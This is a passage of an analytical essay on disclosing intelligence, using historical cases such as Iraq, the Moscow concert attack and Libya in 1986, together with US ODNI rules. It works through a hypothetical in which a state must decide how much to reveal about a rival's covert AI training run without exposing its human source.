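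The American government had also been selective. In October 2002, days before Congress was due to vote on authorizing force, it published a summary of its main intelligence estimate on Iraq. Dudding, writing in the Yale Law Journal, notes that the summary left out every dissent and exaggerated the conclusions. Powell was more open about Iraq's aluminium tubes, telling the Council that some experts thought Iraq had bought them for rockets and not for enriching uranium. Those experts turned out to be right.

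Nilsson (2025), in *Intelligence and Strategic Communication*, writes that this damaged the credibility of American intelligence for decades. He contrasts Powell's presentation with Adlai Stevenson's at the UN in 1962, when the American photographs did show Soviet missile sites in Cuba. Critics of the American and British warnings about Ukraine brought up Iraq, and memories of Iraq contributed to French and German doubts in 2021. Britain's 2004 Butler Report on the use of intelligence about Iraq called for governments to explain the limits of intelligence and to separate assessment clearly from advocacy, according to King's College London's *Why are governments sharing intelligence on the Ukraine war with the public*.

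### The warning before the Moscow concert hall attack

A true warning can fail too, even when it would help the state that receives it. On 7 March 2024, the American embassy in Moscow warned that extremists planned to attack large gatherings, including concerts, within 48 hours. Britain, Canada, Germany and several other countries soon issued similar alerts, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Comments show Putin dismissed Western warnings of Moscow attack as blackmail*. *Why Russia’s Vast Security Services Fell Short on Deadly Attack* (2024) reported that the CIA had privately warned Russian officials the day before the embassy's alert, naming ISIS-K, a branch of the Islamic State.

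On 19 March, President Putin called the Western statements "outright blackmail" intended to frighten and destabilize Russian society. Three days later, gunmen killed at least 143 people at Crocus City Hall, just outside Moscow.

Both governments had an interest in preventing the attack, so in theory Russia could believe the warning. But its credibility depended on how Russia saw American interests, and the two countries were on opposite sides of the war in Ukraine. The alert also covered a period of 48 hours, which had passed without an attack by the time Putin spoke. Someone already inclined to distrust the Americans could have taken that as proof of a false alarm.

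Some Russian officials may have believed the warning. On the day of the embassy's alert, Russia's security service, the FSB, announced that it had killed Islamic State militants who were planning to attack a Moscow synagogue (The Moscow Times, 2024). So the FSB had its own grounds for taking the threat seriously. Putin's speech shows what he wanted to say in public about an American warning, which may not be what his officials thought of it.

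The attack also did not make the United States more believable to the Kremlin. Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Crocus City Hall Concert Attack* (2024) argues that Russian leaders took the warning as "proof" that the Americans were involved. If State A turns out to know a great deal about State B's data centre, State B may likewise say that State A's agents must have sabotaged the site or planted the evidence.

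Iran also ignored a private American warning, more than a week before bombings in Kerman killed over 90 people in January 2024, according to Iran International's *Repeating Iran's Mistake, Putin Dismissed US Warnings Of Terror Attack*. Both governments were long-standing opponents of the United States, so neither case shows how an ally or an uncommitted state would have reacted.

Russia later acknowledged receiving the American information but complained that it was too general, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Blame game* (2024), which cited the state news agency TASS. The private warning did name the group. A person's name, a phone number or a meeting place would have been more useful to the FSB, but it could also have revealed how the Americans got their information.

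## Deciding whether a release is worth the risk to the source

Like the Americans who warned Russia, State A has to choose between saying more and protecting its source. Before it shows anyone the engineer's evidence, it has to decide what response it hopes for and whether that response is worth the risk of losing him.

### What a release is meant to achieve

| Aim | What the evidence has to show | When to release it |
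|---|---|---|
| Deter State B | That State A knows about the plan and will act on it | Before the training run starts, or soon after |
| Build a coalition | A breach that sceptical governments can check | Weeks before they have to act |
| Attribute blame | Who ordered the run | Once the evidence is complete, even if the run is over |
| Deny a pretext | The false story State B is about to tell | Before State B tells it |
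| Justify action already chosen | The grounds on which State A acted | On the day of the action or just after |

A single file rarely serves every aim. To deter State B's leaders, State A might only need to mention the run's internal code name. An uncommitted government would learn nothing from it but might believe a 90-day log showing a single job on nearly all the chips. By the time the log covered 90 days, however, the run would have been over the limit for about three weeks. If State B plans to pass the site off as a weather-forecasting centre, State A needs a source among the officials preparing that story, and the engineer may never have met them.

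When a state defends something it has already done, its critics often determine when it has to respond. Riemer (2024), in *Exposure Under Fire*, notes that Israel's disclosures during the Gaza war were usually reactive. An agency that has to answer an accusation within hours has little time to check what its answer would expose.

Deterrence is the hardest aim to assess afterwards. As Nilsson points out, when deterrence works there is usually nothing to see, and outsiders rarely learn why the other side held back. If State B never starts the run, State A won't know whether its release was the reason.

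### Disclosure as pressure and as performance

Riemer and Sobelman (2019), in *Coercive Disclosure*, argue that Israel has come to publish intelligence it worked hard to get as a means of coercion, much as other states use military or economic threats. A release can also do some damage by itself. Riemer (2020), in *First an Inch, then a Mile*, describes how Israel published the locations of workshops where Hezbollah was trying to make precision missiles, which forced Hezbollah to move the work and delayed it. State B can't move a 300-megawatt data centre, but it could copy the half-trained model to another large site and continue training there.

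In a later article, Riemer and Sobelman accept that coercive disclosure can fail against an opponent that is determined or can withstand public pressure. One of their cases is the campaign Turkey aimed at both Saudi Arabia and the United States after the 2018 murder of the journalist Jamal Khashoggi. Turkey shared a translated transcript of the killing with other intelligence services, and CNN published parts of it, citing a non-Turkish source. When Riemer and Sobelman wrote, Turkey still hadn't published the recording itself.

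A release can also suggest that a state has nothing stronger planned. Riemer (2022), in *Intelligence and the War in Ukraine*, argues that Western governments would have guarded their sources more carefully if they had intended to fight Russia, because they would have needed those sources in the war. State B could draw a similar conclusion if State A published its best evidence and announced no sanctions. Israel has faced a version of this problem because of its repeated disclosures. Riemer warns that if such disclosures bring no further consequences, the adversary may decide it is safe to continue.

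Riemer has also analysed disclosure as performance, in which the staging has its own effect. *Out of the Shadows* (Jones, 2026) draws on this work to argue that public releases strengthen a state's diplomacy and help it project power. In April 2018, Prime Minister Netanyahu unveiled files that Israeli agents had taken from Iran's nuclear archive, shortly before President Trump decided to leave the nuclear agreement with Iran. Few viewers could have judged the files, but the event drew attention to Iran just when Israel wanted it. That September, Netanyahu showed the UN pictures of what he called a "secret atomic warehouse" in Tehran and asked international inspectors to visit it, which at least gave other governments something to check.

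Regular releases create expectations. If State A publishes evidence on every site it finds, State B may take silence about another site as a sign that State A can't see it. State A may then feel pressure to release evidence it would otherwise have withheld.

### A rule for the decision

Seto (2022), in *Weaponized Disclosure of Intelligence in the Russia-Ukraine War*, calls the conflict between using intelligence and protecting its source the "disclosure dilemma". As a simple rule, State A should release the evidence only if the expected benefit exceeds the expected loss. The expected benefit is the increase in the chance of the wanted response multiplied by the value of that response. The expected loss is the chance of losing the source multiplied by the source's value.

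Suppose State A wants its allies to demand an inspection of the site. It values that demand at 100 and the engineer at 50. The allies have already seen satellite pictures, so there is a 30% chance that they will make the demand even if State A releases nothing more.

| Choice | Chance of the response | Expected gain | Risk to the source | Expected loss | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No release | 30% | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0 |
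| Full release | 45% | 15% × 100 = 15 | 40% | 40% × 50 = 20 | −5 |
| Tearline | 40% | 10% × 100 = 10 | 10% | 10% × 50 = 5 | +5 |

The tearline keeps two-thirds of the gain with a quarter of the risk. State A would have to value the inspection much more for full release to be the best choice. Full release would be better than silence if the inspection were worth more than about 133, but better than the tearline only if it were worth more than 300, because full release adds 30 percentage points of risk for only 5 more points of persuasion.

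The risk to the source is probably the least reliable number in the table. Riemer explains that a state doesn't know what the other side's spy-catchers have already worked out, so it can't tell whether a release will give them the last clue they need. State B might already know, for example, that somebody on the scheduling team has been meeting a foreigner. The tearline breaks even at a 20% risk, so the true risk could be twice State A's estimate before the release became a mistake. At 25%, the expected loss would be 12.5 and State A should stay silent.

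Even a carefully worded release carries some risk, because State B can react without identifying the source. Seto notes that mere suspicion of spying can lead a target to hunt for informants or change its encryption. But State A should count only the risk that its release adds. If the engineer is about to leave the country with his family, State A loses much less by using what he said.

Riemer suggests that agencies also develop some sources with publication in mind. State A might do this by placing a heat sensor on land it owns near the site, accepting that publishing the readings will reveal the sensor's position.

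### Consequences that are hard to price

The engineer's value of 50 may cover only what he can say about this run. If he would also have warned State A about the next run, he might be worth 100, and the tearline's net gain would fall to zero. State A will tend to undervalue him because the benefit of a release is immediate, while it has to guess at future warnings.

The engineer could also go to prison or be killed. State A can assign a value to a lost satellite view, but weighing his life the same way is much harder to defend. State A could get him out of State B before the release, which would protect him but end his reporting. If it abandons him, it may gain a reputation for endangering sources, which Riemer warns may make it harder to recruit new ones.

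State B may also retaliate, and the way State A releases the evidence affects how likely that is. Israel used to leak anonymously to foreign newspapers, which let both sides pretend that nothing official had happened. Riemer points out that announcements by named Israeli officials make this harder and invite a response. State B could expel State A's diplomats or attack its computer networks. It could also divert chips from other work to finish the training run before anyone acts.

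A release can harm other sources even if State B never finds the engineer. Every declassified report shows an adversary that somebody is spying on a particular person or organization, according to Jones, so the adversary can tighten security there. After a report about the data centre, State B might search every employee's phone. Other governments planning a secret training run would also learn what to hide.

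A release about AI can also spread the dangerous capability it describes, which an ordinary source-protection review could miss. Suppose the engineer's file explains how State B got the same ability from a third of the computation. If State A publishes that explanation to show why the run is alarming, it helps every other developer do the same. A test score on pathogen design may be safe to release even when the questions and answers behind it are not. State A therefore needs the text read by both someone who understands the technology and someone who knows the source.

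### The Libyan messages of 1986

On 5 April 1986, a bomb exploded in La Belle, a West Berlin discotheque popular with American soldiers. The blast killed two American soldiers and a Turkish woman and injured about 230 people. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the United States, had been reading messages between Tripoli and Libya's mission in East Berlin. On 14 April, American aircraft bombed Libya, and President Reagan explained the strike on television.

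The History Reader's *President Ronald Reagan and Libya* reproduces part of the speech. Reagan said that on 25 March, Tripoli had ordered the mission to attack Americans and "cause maximum and indiscriminate casualties". On 4 April, he said, the mission told Tripoli that the attack would take place the next morning, and it then reported the attack's success. He called the evidence direct, precise and irrefutable. He didn't mention intercepts, but he gave the dates, both ends of the exchange and the substance of three messages, so Libyan officials could easily work out that the messages had been intercepted.

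The intelligence helped to win support, though Reagan's speech may have contributed little. The American government also claimed to have intercepted orders for further attacks on more than 30 targets, which allowed it to describe the bombing as self-defence. This argument appeared crucial in winning over the British government, according to Time's *Hitting the Source*. But some of the bombers had flown from England, so Britain had agreed before Reagan went on television. American envoys had also briefed European leaders in person. A senior official in Bonn told Hersh (1987, *Target Qaddafi*) that West German officials remained sceptical even after receiving a tape of the intercepts. The speech added a public justification, which Reagan might have been able to give with fewer details.

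The best evidence that Libya changed its communications is an order from Tripoli on 18 April, four days after the speech, telling posts abroad to stop sending enciphered messages. The damage may have gone further. Libya bought cipher machines from Crypto AG, a Swiss company secretly owned by the CIA and West German intelligence, which had rigged the machines. Daily Herald's *For decades, CIA read encrypted communications of allies and adversaries*, a reprint of a Washington Post investigation, reports that careless public statements by Reagan and others tipped off foreign targets. Another reprint, The News' *The intelligence coup of the century*, says more cautiously that Reagan "appears to have jeopardized" the operation.

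It is fairly certain that Libya changed its practice that April, but less certain that the speech was the reason. An American magazine had suggested on 7 April that the United States was reading Libyan messages, and the Financial Times made a similar claim the day before Tripoli's order. Libya might also have changed its ciphers simply because it had just been bombed. The order doesn't show how long the silence lasted or what Libya used instead. The wider operation survived, and the CIA went on using Crypto until 2018. Losing it would have been a serious setback, because Crypto machines at times accounted for about 40% of the foreign government messages that the NSA decoded.

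An earlier private warning had exposed less. On 27 March, American diplomats told East Germany to restrain the Libyans, who they said were planning an attack in West Berlin. The East Germans wrongly concluded that the United States had an agent among the plotters. Their mistake would have drawn attention away from the intercepts, but an innocent person could have suffered for it.

### Who decides, and who leans on them

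In the United States, the rules on classification come from presidential orders, so the president can overrule an agency that wants to keep something secret. Under a 2009 order, an agency can normally declassify material it classified itself. The director of national intelligence can also declassify material about sources and methods after consulting the agency concerned. Major cases still tend to go to the president. Jones writes that most senior intelligence and military officials thought President Biden had to make the decision to share intelligence on Russia's plans for Ukraine.

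Britain spreads the responsibility more widely. By law, the head of each intelligence agency must ensure that the agency discloses information only for limited purposes, such as national security or criminal proceedings. Ministers, advised by the agencies, decide on politically important releases, and the prime minister has overall responsibility for intelligence.

A leader may have reasons to publish that are unrelated to the foreign audience. In 2019, Netanyahu revealed more nuclear sites in Iran about a week before an election. His office said professionals had recommended the disclosure, while his opponents accused him of exploiting state security for his campaign. Former senior officials told Riemer that most of Israel's recent disclosures had served the personal interests of politicians and intelligence officers. A politician in this position who applies the rule counts votes as part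 of the expected gain, although the source still bears the risk.

The Libyan case shows that pressure to release intelligence can come from a leader's own staff. Hersh reports that intercepts from around the time of the Berlin bombing went straight to the White House without the NSA's Middle East and North Africa specialists seeing them. An aide then proposed that Reagan declassify them in a speech. A White House official told Hersh that this was meant to get around the president and prevent "any second thoughts" about bombing Libya. Hersh relied on anonymous officials, and one from the State Department told him he had seen no sign of bad faith. The Americans seem to have been right about who was responsible, since a Berlin court concluded in 2001 that Libya's secret service had helped plan the attack, but the White House had skipped a check that might have caught a mistake.

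The people who argue for secrecy have interests too. Riemer observes that a monopoly on information gives Israel's security establishment much of its influence over decisions. An agency can also cite a source's safety to hide an embarrassing failure, such as not having noticed the site sooner. The Crypto investigation raises the more serious possibility that the United States sometimes kept quiet about atrocities so it could keep reading the messages of those responsible. The Daily Herald article doesn't establish that this happened, and the secret CIA and German histories it draws on largely avoid the subject. If it did happen, the United States protected its source rather than people the intelligence could have helped.

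Riemer recommends that the officials who propose a release not be the ones who assess the danger to its source. Everyone involved would sign a form recording their approval or objections, including any conditions on timing and the amount of detail. He also wants agencies to start by asking what has to stay secret, instead of what they can release. In State A's case, the engineer's handlers would have to support any objection by pointing to the sentence that would give him away. Somebody could then try to write a safer one.

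## Writing the tearline

The United States publishes its rules for writing safer versions of a secret report, so suppose State A follows them.

### What the American rules require

The main rules are in Directive 209, which ODNI issued in 2012. A tearline's facts and judgments must stay consistent with the original report, but the writer may leave out eight kinds of information. Several concern where the intelligence came from, such as material that a foreign government supplied under restrictions or details that would identify a source. The writer may also omit covert action and anything a court has ordered the agency to withhold.

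A report needs a tearline from the start if it contains information about a threat and is marked ORCON (originator control), which means that whoever produced the intelligence decides who else may receive or use it. ODNI exempts the president's daily briefing and finished assessments that combine all kinds of sources. A raw report of what the engineer said would therefore need a tearline. An assessment combining his account with satellite pictures wouldn't, though a reader could still ask for one.

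The agency that produced the report writes the tearline. A diplomat who is about to brief an ally can suggest wording, but the agency must approve it. The agency normally has seven days to answer a request, or 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to the United States or its people. A foreign training run may not count as an imminent threat, and in seven days the example site would perform about a tenth of the computation the agreement allows. If the agency refuses, it must give reasons, and the diplomat's department can appeal to the head of the agency.

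Directive 208, ODNI's *Maximizing the Utility of Analytic Products*, tells analysts to think first about who will read a report and what they need. If two reports of similar credibility contain the same information, analysts should use the one with the lower classification. State A should therefore use a commercial picture instead of a secret one that shows the same thing. Every sanitized version must also match the original in its facts, judgments, confidence levels and probability terms.

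Directive 206, ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, contains the rules for describing sources. Analysts add short notes on matters such as a source's access, motives and possible bias. ODNI also encourages them to summarize the sources as a whole and say which ones support or contradict each other. Sanitized copies should keep as much of this as is safe, but agencies remove all of it before publication. The public therefore gets less help in judging the sources than other readers do, though it may have the least reason to trust the agency.

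Directive 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), gives words of probability fixed meanings, such as 55–80% for "likely" and 80–95% for "very likely". Analysts can also state their confidence in a judgment, based on the quality of the evidence and reasoning. They must not put a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two. ODNI doesn't define "moderate confidence", so a foreign reader may not know how much to trust a judgment described that way. One former analyst wrote in The Cipher Brief that only a tiny percentage of the thousands of assessments they had written or edited used the directive's probability scale.

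ODNI also forbids analysts to shape an assessment for advocacy, which is awkward for a tearline meant to persuade. State A's writer can omit a test score to protect the engineer, but she can't omit a doubt just to strengthen the case.

None of the four directives appears to have changed in 2025 or 2026. The Federation of American Scientists' list, *Intelligence Community Directives*, shows 2025 amendments to other directives but not to these. However, it omits technical amendments that appear in ODNI's copy of Directive 203, so it may have missed other small changes. All four were still on ODNI's official list, also titled *Intelligence Community Directives*, in July 2026, under a notice that intelligence policies were "under review for compliance with Executive direction".

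Practice may have changed more than the rules. Banco and Landay (2026) reported in *Exclusive-US intelligence sharing has fractured under Trump, officials say* that intelligence sharing across the federal government had slowed and in some cases temporarily stopped. They cited eight current and former officials and people briefed on the matter.

### One report in four versions

Suppose State A's original report reads:

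> TOP SECRET. An engineer who schedules jobs at the State B site told us on 20 April that one training run began there on 3 March and should last 90 days. He has reported accurately for two years. He also saw on a colleague's screen that the half-trained model had solved 71% of an internal set of hacking problems, compared with 38% for the previous model. He does not know how the testers chose the problems. The site was at full power on all nine of our satellite's passes between 2 and 18 April. The run will likely pass the agreed limit before it ends. We have moderate confidence in this judgment because the schedule comes from one source and we cannot measure how heavily the site is using its chips.

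For State A's own cleared staff, it becomes:

> SECRET. A source with direct access to the schedule and a record of accurate reporting says one training run began at the State B site on 3 March and should last 90 days. The same source saw, but cannot explain, an internal test in which the half-trained model solved 71% of a set of hacking problems, compared with 38% for the previous model. Satellite imagery shows the site at full power from 2 to 18 April. The run will likely pass the agreed limit before it ends. Our confidence in this judgment is moderate because the schedule comes from one source and we cannot measure how heavily the site is using its chips.

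This version leaves out the engineer's job, the colleague's screen and the date of the conversation, which State B could have compared with his movements. These readers lose little, because they trust the agency and can still see how good the source is, but they can no longer ask whether he misread a number on somebody else's screen. "Throughout the period" is also a mistake, because the satellite imaged the site nine times and nobody knows what happened between passes. The writer strengthened the claim when she smoothed the sentence, so she should change the phrase to "on every pass".

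The version for close allies reads:

> SECRET, RELEASABLE TO ALLIES. A source with good access says one training run began at the State B site in early March and should last about three months. The source also says the half-trained model did much better than the previous model on an internal hacking test. Satellite imagery shows the site at full power on every pass in the first half of April. The run will likely pass the agreed limit before it ends. We have moderate confidence in this judgment because the schedule comes from one source and we cannot measure how heavily the site is using its chips.

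The tearline omits the exact date and both scores. An ally with its own information about the site can still compare it with "early March", though a match would be less convincing. "Much better" is harder to use because the ally has to trust State A's idea of a big improvement, and its own experts can't judge whether the result is alarming.

A wider group of partners would receive less:

> CONFIDENTIAL. Reporting indicates that State B began one large training run at the site in March. Satellite imagery shows the site at full power in April. The run will likely pass the agreed limit before it ends. We have moderate confidence in this judgment because the date comes from one source and we cannot measure how hard the chips are working.

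These partners learn that State B will probably break the agreement, but not that the model seems to be good at hacking. A government that cares more about the danger than the limit loses its main reason to act. "Reporting" could also mean anything from an intercepted message to a newspaper article, so readers can't tell how close the source was to the events.

The public version reads:

> State B has been carrying out one large training run since the first quarter of this year. A commercial thermal image from 11 April shows the site at full power. At that power, the chips could pass the agreed limit in about ten weeks if nearly all of them trained one model at a typical pace. We judge that the run will likely pass the limit before it ends. We have moderate confidence in this judgment because our information is limited and we cannot measure how heavily the chips are being used.

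Anyone can buy the image and repeat the calculation, but the result only shows what the site could do. The claim that a single run is under way depends on the engineer, and the public has to take State A's word for it. State A still has "moderate confidence" because its judgment hasn't changed, although a reader who sees only this version might reasonably have less.

A strict reading of Directive 206 might even require State A to remove the credit for the commercial image. State A could avoid this by issuing the text as a government statement rather than as a public copy of the assessment.

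### How detail exposes a source

Say six people at the site know the exact start date and 400 know the quarter. If State A publishes only the quarter, State B has 400 suspects instead of six.

But an exact date is also more convincing to a reader who can check it. Suppose an allied service already knows when the run began. If State A had no real source and picked a day of the year at random, it would have a 1 in 365 chance of naming 3 March and about a 1 in 4 chance of naming the right quarter. With a reliable source, it would get both right. A correct date therefore multiplies the odds that State A has a real source by 365, while a correct quarter multiplies them by about 4.

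| Wording | People who know it | Likelihood ratio if the reader can confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| "3 March" | 6 | 365 |
| "Early March" (1–10 March) | 30 | about 37 |
| "March" | 100 | about 12 |
| "The first quarter" | 400 | about 4 |

Most of the public knows nothing about the start date and can't make this check, so giving them the exact day would add little. State A should save precise details for readers who can test them.

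The number of suspects is only a rough guide to the danger. State B can rank 400 people by foreign travel or unexplained money and question the top ten. It may also have given each of the six a slightly different date as a trap, in which case the exact date would identify the engineer.

### Harmless facts in combination

The version for cleared staff could expose the engineer if it leaked. Six people know the start date and perhaps a dozen saw the test scores, but he may be the only person in both groups, so State B could identify him by comparing the two lists of names. The writer should remove the exact date or the scores from this version too, unless somebody needs both.

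The same thing can happen with vaguer facts that State A releases months apart. Suppose State A publishes the quarter. An official later mentions the planned length of the run, which 60 of the 400 people know, and a minister tells an interviewer that the model is good at hacking, which 40 of them know. If knowing one of these last two facts doesn't change a person's chance of knowing the other, State B can expect about 400 × 60/400 × 40/400 = 6 people to know all three. If all 40 are also among the 60, State B has 40 suspects. The engineer is in danger because schedulers don't normally see test results, so few people share his combination of knowledge.

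According to the legal scholar David Pozen, quoted in Just Security, the mosaic theory holds that pieces of information with little value alone can become significant in combination. Jaffer (2010), in *The Mosaic Theory*, accepts that this happens but notes that people usually use the theory as an argument. An agency could use it to block almost any release, since any fact might combine with some other fact. If the handlers object on these grounds, they should name the other fact and estimate how many people know both.

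AI may make such combinations easier to find. In July 2026, the Pentagon removed 25 years of unclassified weapons-testing reports from public view. Responsible Statecraft's *Why would the Pentagon want to hide weapons testing results?* quotes the Pentagon's explanation that adversaries could use AI to "compile disparate, unclassified data points" into detailed profiles of weaknesses. Critics feared that the removal would hide flaws in weapons. The removal didn't work well as a security measure, because POGO, a watchdog group, found the files still on the Pentagon's website in mid-August and republished them.

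State A therefore can't count on being able to retract a fact. It needs a single list of everything it has said about the site, including briefings and ministers' remarks, so a reviewer can check each new sentence against the whole list.

### Comparing two versions

If an ally leaks its version after State A has published the public one, State B can see that State A removed the test result and blurred the start date but was willing to discuss the site's power use. That suggests State A has a source among the people who know about schedules and tests. Finding the changes takes very little work. *State Department Erases 15 Pages of Nuclear History*, a Washington Post reporter's account published by Reader Supported News, describes how a colleague used a program to compare official history volumes and look for alterations.

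Two vague versions can also reveal a more exact fact together than either contains. If one gives the start of the run as the first quarter and another gives it as the spring, State B can work out that State A knows it was March. The writer can prevent this by fitting each range inside the next. "Early March" falls within "March", which falls within "the first quarter", so a reader of all three learns no more about the date than the allies already knew. Nested ranges won't hide which subjects State A left out, so the writer should assume that State B will eventually see every version.

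### Faults to look for before release

| Fault | How it shows | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence rises as caveats disappear | "Will likely pass the limit" becomes "will pass the limit" | Put every version's judgment side by side and compare the words of probability and confidence |
| The claim is too vague to be wrong | "State B may be engaged in worrying AI activity" | Ask what State A could observe, and by when, that would prove the claim false |
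| Versions contradict each other | Allies read "March" and partners read "February" | Check that every vaguer statement is true if the most exact one is |
| One source looks like several | "Multiple reports indicate" | Trace each statement to its origin and count the origins |

Even if every written version passes the first check, an official can misrepresent the intelligence when presenting it. In July 2025, CIA Director John Ratcliffe declassified a review of the 2016 assessment of Russian election interference and described the review as proof that senior officials had "manipulated" intelligence. *When Intelligence Judgments Become the Problem*, an opinion article in The Contrarian by a former senior intelligence officer, argues that the review didn't support this. The review criticized the rushed process but found strong adherence to professional standards. State A should therefore have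 the analysts check the minister's speech as well as the tearline.

Pictures need the same check, because a former insider's worry about overstatement applies to them as well as to speeches. According to another opinion article in The Cipher Brief, polished visuals can suggest more certainty than the intelligence supports. The caption on the heat image should say that the image shows power use and can't show what the chips are doing.

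Vague wording can be useful when it protects a source and the claim can still be proved wrong, as with "the first quarter," which protects the engineer. "Worrying AI activity" is so vague that State A would never have to admit a mistake, and ODNI tells analysts not to avoid difficult judgments to escape being wrong. Such wording also does nothing for State A's reputation, because nobody can later say that State A was right.

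Contradictions can come from politicians as well as careless drafting. Curlee (2026) writes in *What They Want to Hear* that in July 2026 the White House declassified selected raw reports to back claims of election interference that the agencies' finished analysis didn't support. Curlee, who worked at the CIA and in the second Trump White House, openly criticizes the administration, but the danger doesn't depend on her view of its motives. If State A publishes a raw report and an ally has read an assessment with a different conclusion, the ally will want to know which one State A believes.

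A version can also prove wrong after release. If State A discovers that the engineer invented the test score, the cleared staff and the allies both have a false report. When an agency changes its assessment of a source's credibility, ODNI requires it to tell the recipients of the tearline. To do that, State A needs to know who received which version.

The last fault is the hardest to fix. The version for allies attributes both the start date and the test result to "the same source" so that nobody counts the engineer as two sources. But if that version leaks, State B will know to look for one person who knew both facts. State A shouldn't solve this by letting its allies believe there are two sources. If the handlers think the phrase is too dangerous, the writer should remove the test result and accept a weaker report.

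## Getting consent from those who supplied the intelligence

State A can decide how much to reveal about its own engineer, but it has less freedom with intelligence that others supplied, which may include its best material.

### Originator control and the third-party rule

Originator control lets the producer of a piece of intelligence decide who else may receive or use it, and it binds readers both inside and outside the government. If State A's signals agency intercepts a call between managers at the site, neither State A's foreign ministry nor an ally with a copy can pass on the report without the agency's permission. The third-party rule covers only what one state gives another, which the recipient may not pass to anyone else without the giver's consent. *Surveillance by intelligence services*, a report by the European Union's human rights agency, uses both names for a single rule, which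 also forbids the recipient to use the intelligence for a new purpose.

State A's leader can overrule State A's own agency if it refuses consent, but if an ally intercepted the call and refuses, nobody in State A can overrule the ally.

States accept these rules partly because each of them sometimes supplies intelligence. An ally will share more if it trusts State A to keep the material secret. The ally also knows better than State A what would expose its source. State A might think a sentence is harmless because it doesn't know that only four people were on the call.

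The third-party rule rests largely on informal arrangements, so a state that feels betrayed usually responds by sharing less. In May 2017, American officials leaked details of the Manchester Arena bombing investigation to reporters. British police stopped sharing information about the case with the United States, then resumed within about a day, after receiving assurances. The same month, President Trump told Russia's foreign minister about an Islamic State plot without the permission of the country that had supplied the intelligence, reportedly Israel. Israel and the United States kept working together, but they depended heavily on each other, and a newer partner might have been less forgiving.

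### Asking for permission

Before asking for consent, State A has to identify who supplied the intelligence in each sentence of its draft. Under ODNI's *Application of Dissemination Controls*, an assessment that includes originator-controlled material may go only to people already allowed to see that material unless the originator agrees to wider release, so one sentence of it can restrict the whole report.

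The request must name the proposed readers and uses. The originating agency must review it within three days and generally answer within seven. If the request is time-critical, the agency has 24 hours, and ODNI's examples of time-critical requests include "diplomatic intercession". A diplomat trying to stop a training run might get an answer sooner than under the tearline rules, where the 24-hour deadline covers only imminent threats. As with tearlines, the agency must give reasons for a refusal, but with these requests the diplomat's department can appeal to the director of national intelligence. Agencies can approve extra readers in advance, which would save State A time later.

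Permission to act on a report is separate from permission to read it. ODNI forbids recipients to take investigative, operational or legal action on originator-controlled intelligence without the originator's advance permission. For example, if a customs service seized a shipment of "tea" bound for State B as soon as it read that the shipment contained chips, the smugglers would know that someone had informed on them.

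### Giving it to a foreign government

A separate American directive, ODNI's *Foreign Disclosure and Release of Classified National Intelligence* (number 403), covers sharing intelligence with other governments. ODNI issued it in March 2013 but made it public only in October 2015 (Aftergood 2015, *On Foreign Disclosure of U.S. Intelligence*). The directive distinguishes "disclosure", which means showing intelligence to a foreign official, from "release", which means letting the official keep a copy. State A's ambassador would be disclosing a page if she showed it to an official and took it back after the meeting.

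Officials may approve sharing intelligence with a foreign government only if they expect an identifiable benefit to the United States and think that government will probably protect the intelligence. In exceptional cases, they can accept weak protection if the benefit outweighs the likely damage. This exception may be the only way to show any intelligence to some uncommitted states. The agency that owns the intelligence should answer a routine request within seven working days. If it refuses, the requester can propose other wording, and the agency must help look for a version it can accept. The director of national intelligence settles disputes that the agencies can't resolve.

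But ODNI's *Criteria for Foreign Disclosure and Release of Classified National Intelligence* forbids officials to pass on a partner's intelligence without the partner's consent, and it provides no exception. Giving a country intelligence about itself generally requires the director's approval too. If State A followed these rules, it would need approval at that level before privately warning State B's leaders that one of their companies was hiding the run from them.

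Much routine sharing happens under standing arrangements that list the topics and countries they cover. ODNI's *Procedures for Foreign Disclosure and Release Requiring Interagency Coordination* treats a new topic or country as a major change, which needs the director's approval, coordination with the CIA and a foreign policy review. If State A's arrangements don't mention AI training, it should add the topic before it has intelligence to share. In a crisis, the director can authorize sharing about a particular event, and ODNI's *Criteria and Conditions for Emergency Foreign Disclosure and Release* sets out a separate procedure for emergencies.

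### Who usually receives what

| Group | What members usually receive | What State A might share about the site |
|---|---|---|
| Five Eyes (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) | Many intercepts, some of them raw, and detailed assessments | The start date as "early March", and the hacking result |
| Close bilateral partners | Reports on agreed topics, often in exchange for something | The same, if AI is an agreed topic |
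| NATO | Finished assessments and briefings suitable for all 32 members | The start date as "March", without the hacking result |
| Ad hoc coalitions | What members need for one joint task | A page to read during a meeting |

The Five Eyes partnership grew out of a 1946 British-American agreement on intercepted communications, so its members have had decades to align their security rules. NATO depends mainly on the intelligence its members choose to contribute, as they did before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. These are general patterns, and a bilateral partner with its own sources in State B might see more than a Five Eyes member with none.

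The size of the group matters because any member can leak. If each recipient government had a 1% chance of leaking a report, sharing it with four would carry a 4% risk of a leak, and sharing it with 31 a 27% risk.

Markings on American documents put these choices into practice. ODNI's guide to release markings, also titled *Application of Dissemination Controls*, lists NOFORN for intelligence that no foreign government may see without the originator's consent, REL TO for intelligence that named countries may keep, and DISPLAY ONLY for intelligence they may see but not keep.

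### The Binyam Mohamed case

A court can also publish a partner's intelligence against the wishes of both governments. In 2002, Pakistan arrested Binyam Mohamed, an Ethiopian who had lived in Britain. American officials interrogated him there, and an officer from MI5, Britain's domestic security service, interviewed him. The United States later held him at Guantánamo Bay. In 2008, facing a possible military trial, he asked the High Court in London to order the British government to hand over documents supporting his claim that he had confessed under torture.

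The court largely sided with him that August, but its published judgment omitted seven short paragraphs summarizing what the CIA had told MI5 about his treatment. The foreign secretary, David Miliband, argued that publishing them would breach the "control principle", as British officials call the originator's right to decide. An American official had written that disclosure could harm existing arrangements for sharing intelligence. The judges took this as a threat and kept the paragraphs secret in February 2009, although Miliband denied that the Americans had threatened to break off cooperation. In October the judges decided to publish them, and Miliband appealed.

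All three appeal judges ruled for publication, according to the Court of Appeal's *Summary of the judgments given on 10 February 2010*, but their reasons differed. Lord Neuberger explained in a follow-up judgment, the Court of Appeal's *The Queen on the application of Binyam Mohamed*, that he would have accepted Miliband's view of the danger on the facts as they stood when the High Court ruled. He changed his mind because an American court had since published findings about Mohamed's mistreatment, which left much less to protect.

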